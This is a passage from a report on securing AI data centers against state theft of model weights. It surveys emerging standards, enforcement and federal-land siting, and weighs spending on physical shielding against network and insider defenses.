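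The plan also works only if the company decides in time. If it switches to SL5 after discovering a theft, it has already lost that model and would need another six months to secure the next one. Managers would have to act on an earlier warning, such as a jump in their models' abilities, while competitors operated without the restrictions.

### What designers can build to

No finished standard specifies how to build an AI data center that can withstand attacks by a state. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards in February 2026 and found that none was designed for AI training. Ordinary data centers focus their defenses on traffic that enters or leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, too fast for ordinary inspection equipment and over connections that have no place to install it. The foundation also found too little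 protection for checkpoints, the complete, portable copies of a model's weights that a company saves during training in case of a failure.

The foundation recommended starting from the US government's strictest general set of controls and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 draft does. Several groups are now working on such additions.

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is one of the first results. It compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that NIST has already studied and divides the computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management. These zones are based on what the machines do and are unrelated to the Red and Black Zones of the SL5 draft. The NIST draft leaves the building to a separate initiative, so it gives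 no guidance on physical layout. NIST accepted comments until September 25, 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft treats security in shared data centers as a joint duty of operators, tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators.

The program of NIST's July 2026 workshop on AI data center security included two further efforts from outside the SL5 Task Force (NIST, 2026). RAND presented a standard for SL3, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies, presented a framework for a general standard. SL3 is meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders, so a building that met it would not necessarily be ready for SL5.

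The program also included AI705, an addition to ICD 705 by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force. It covers secure work areas and protection against emanations in AI data centers, two subjects on which the SL5 draft relies heavily on older documents. It would be the most useful item in the program for designers who are about to reserve space for a shield.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes the European standards body's requirements for protecting AI models in storage, transmission and use, isolating customers from one another, and recovering after an interrupted training run. These are mainly computing-platform features that an owner can add after construction.

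It is also unclear who would enforce these standards. RAND has described four possibilities: government enforcement for developers of high-risk models, a government program that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government help. If a federal customer insisted on a secure building, landlords would see demand like that which defense contractors already create for SCIFs. Thiergart suggested instead rewarding companies that reach a certain security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

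### Building on government land

A company could solve several siting and supervision problems by building on land the government already guards. The AI Action Plan proposed opening federal land to data centers. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 Department of Energy sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants. The highest-ranked were the Stargate site and the Pantex plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. The United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons at Pantex and makes many of their non-nuclear parts in Kansas City.

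RAND ranked the sites on energy, infrastructure, environment and local conditions, but not on security. Two sites with established guard forces still ranked near the top, so a company may sometimes find both power and security at the same site. The government would also have more authority than a private landowner to search the surrounding area.

A data center behind a guarded fence would still need a supervised crew and a shielded floor. If it were near a weapons plant, foreign spies could have a second reason to watch the place. Construction workers and technicians would need permission to enter, which could slow a project on a ten-month schedule. The company would also have the government as its landlord.

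### Whether the money belongs elsewhere

Critics of secure construction can point out that thieves have easier ways to get the weights than breaking into the building. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also covered the findings. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But in an August risk report, the company had said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard.

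Insiders are a proven danger too. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. By contrast, nobody has published an attack that recovered a large model's weights from a data center's emissions. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, 61% of respondents ranked human threats, internal or external, among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware. The gap is small, and the survey measured concerns rather than incidents.

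The arithmetic supports the critics for now. Suppose a state tries three independent routes, with a 50% chance of success over the network, 30% through an insider and 2% through the building. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.50 × 0.70 × 0.98) = 66%

Perfect physical security would reduce this only to 65%, while halving the network risk would reduce it to 49%. A company in that position should spend its next dollar on network security.

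Physical security matters more as the other defenses improve. If the company cut the network and insider risks to 2% each, the same as the building's, the total risk would be about 6%, and perfect walls would remove a third of it. The building's risk would probably also rise, because attackers would turn to it once the network became difficult. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the same whenever the network starts out as by far the weakest route.

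The strongest reply is that a company can still improve its network in the third year of a building's life, but by then it can't put a shield under the racks without closing the hall. The $50 million for one protected hall would pay 100 security engineers for a year, at an assumed $500,000 each, but the protection would last as long as the building. Spread over 20 years, it costs $2.5 million a year, the same as five engineers. The cheapest preparations, such as photographs of the steel, a better layout and a clause in the lease, would take almost no money from the security team.

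Money spent on the building also helps against insiders, because the layout determines how many people come near the racks.

This reply assumes that the company will eventually fix its networks and vet its staff. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more about cybersecurity and that the government should require them to. If the labs don't do more, attackers could still take the easier routes through networks and staff, even if the hall is shielded. A company at SL3 therefore has good reason to spend most of its security budget on networks and people, and to limit secure construction to the one or two halls it expects to hold its best models.
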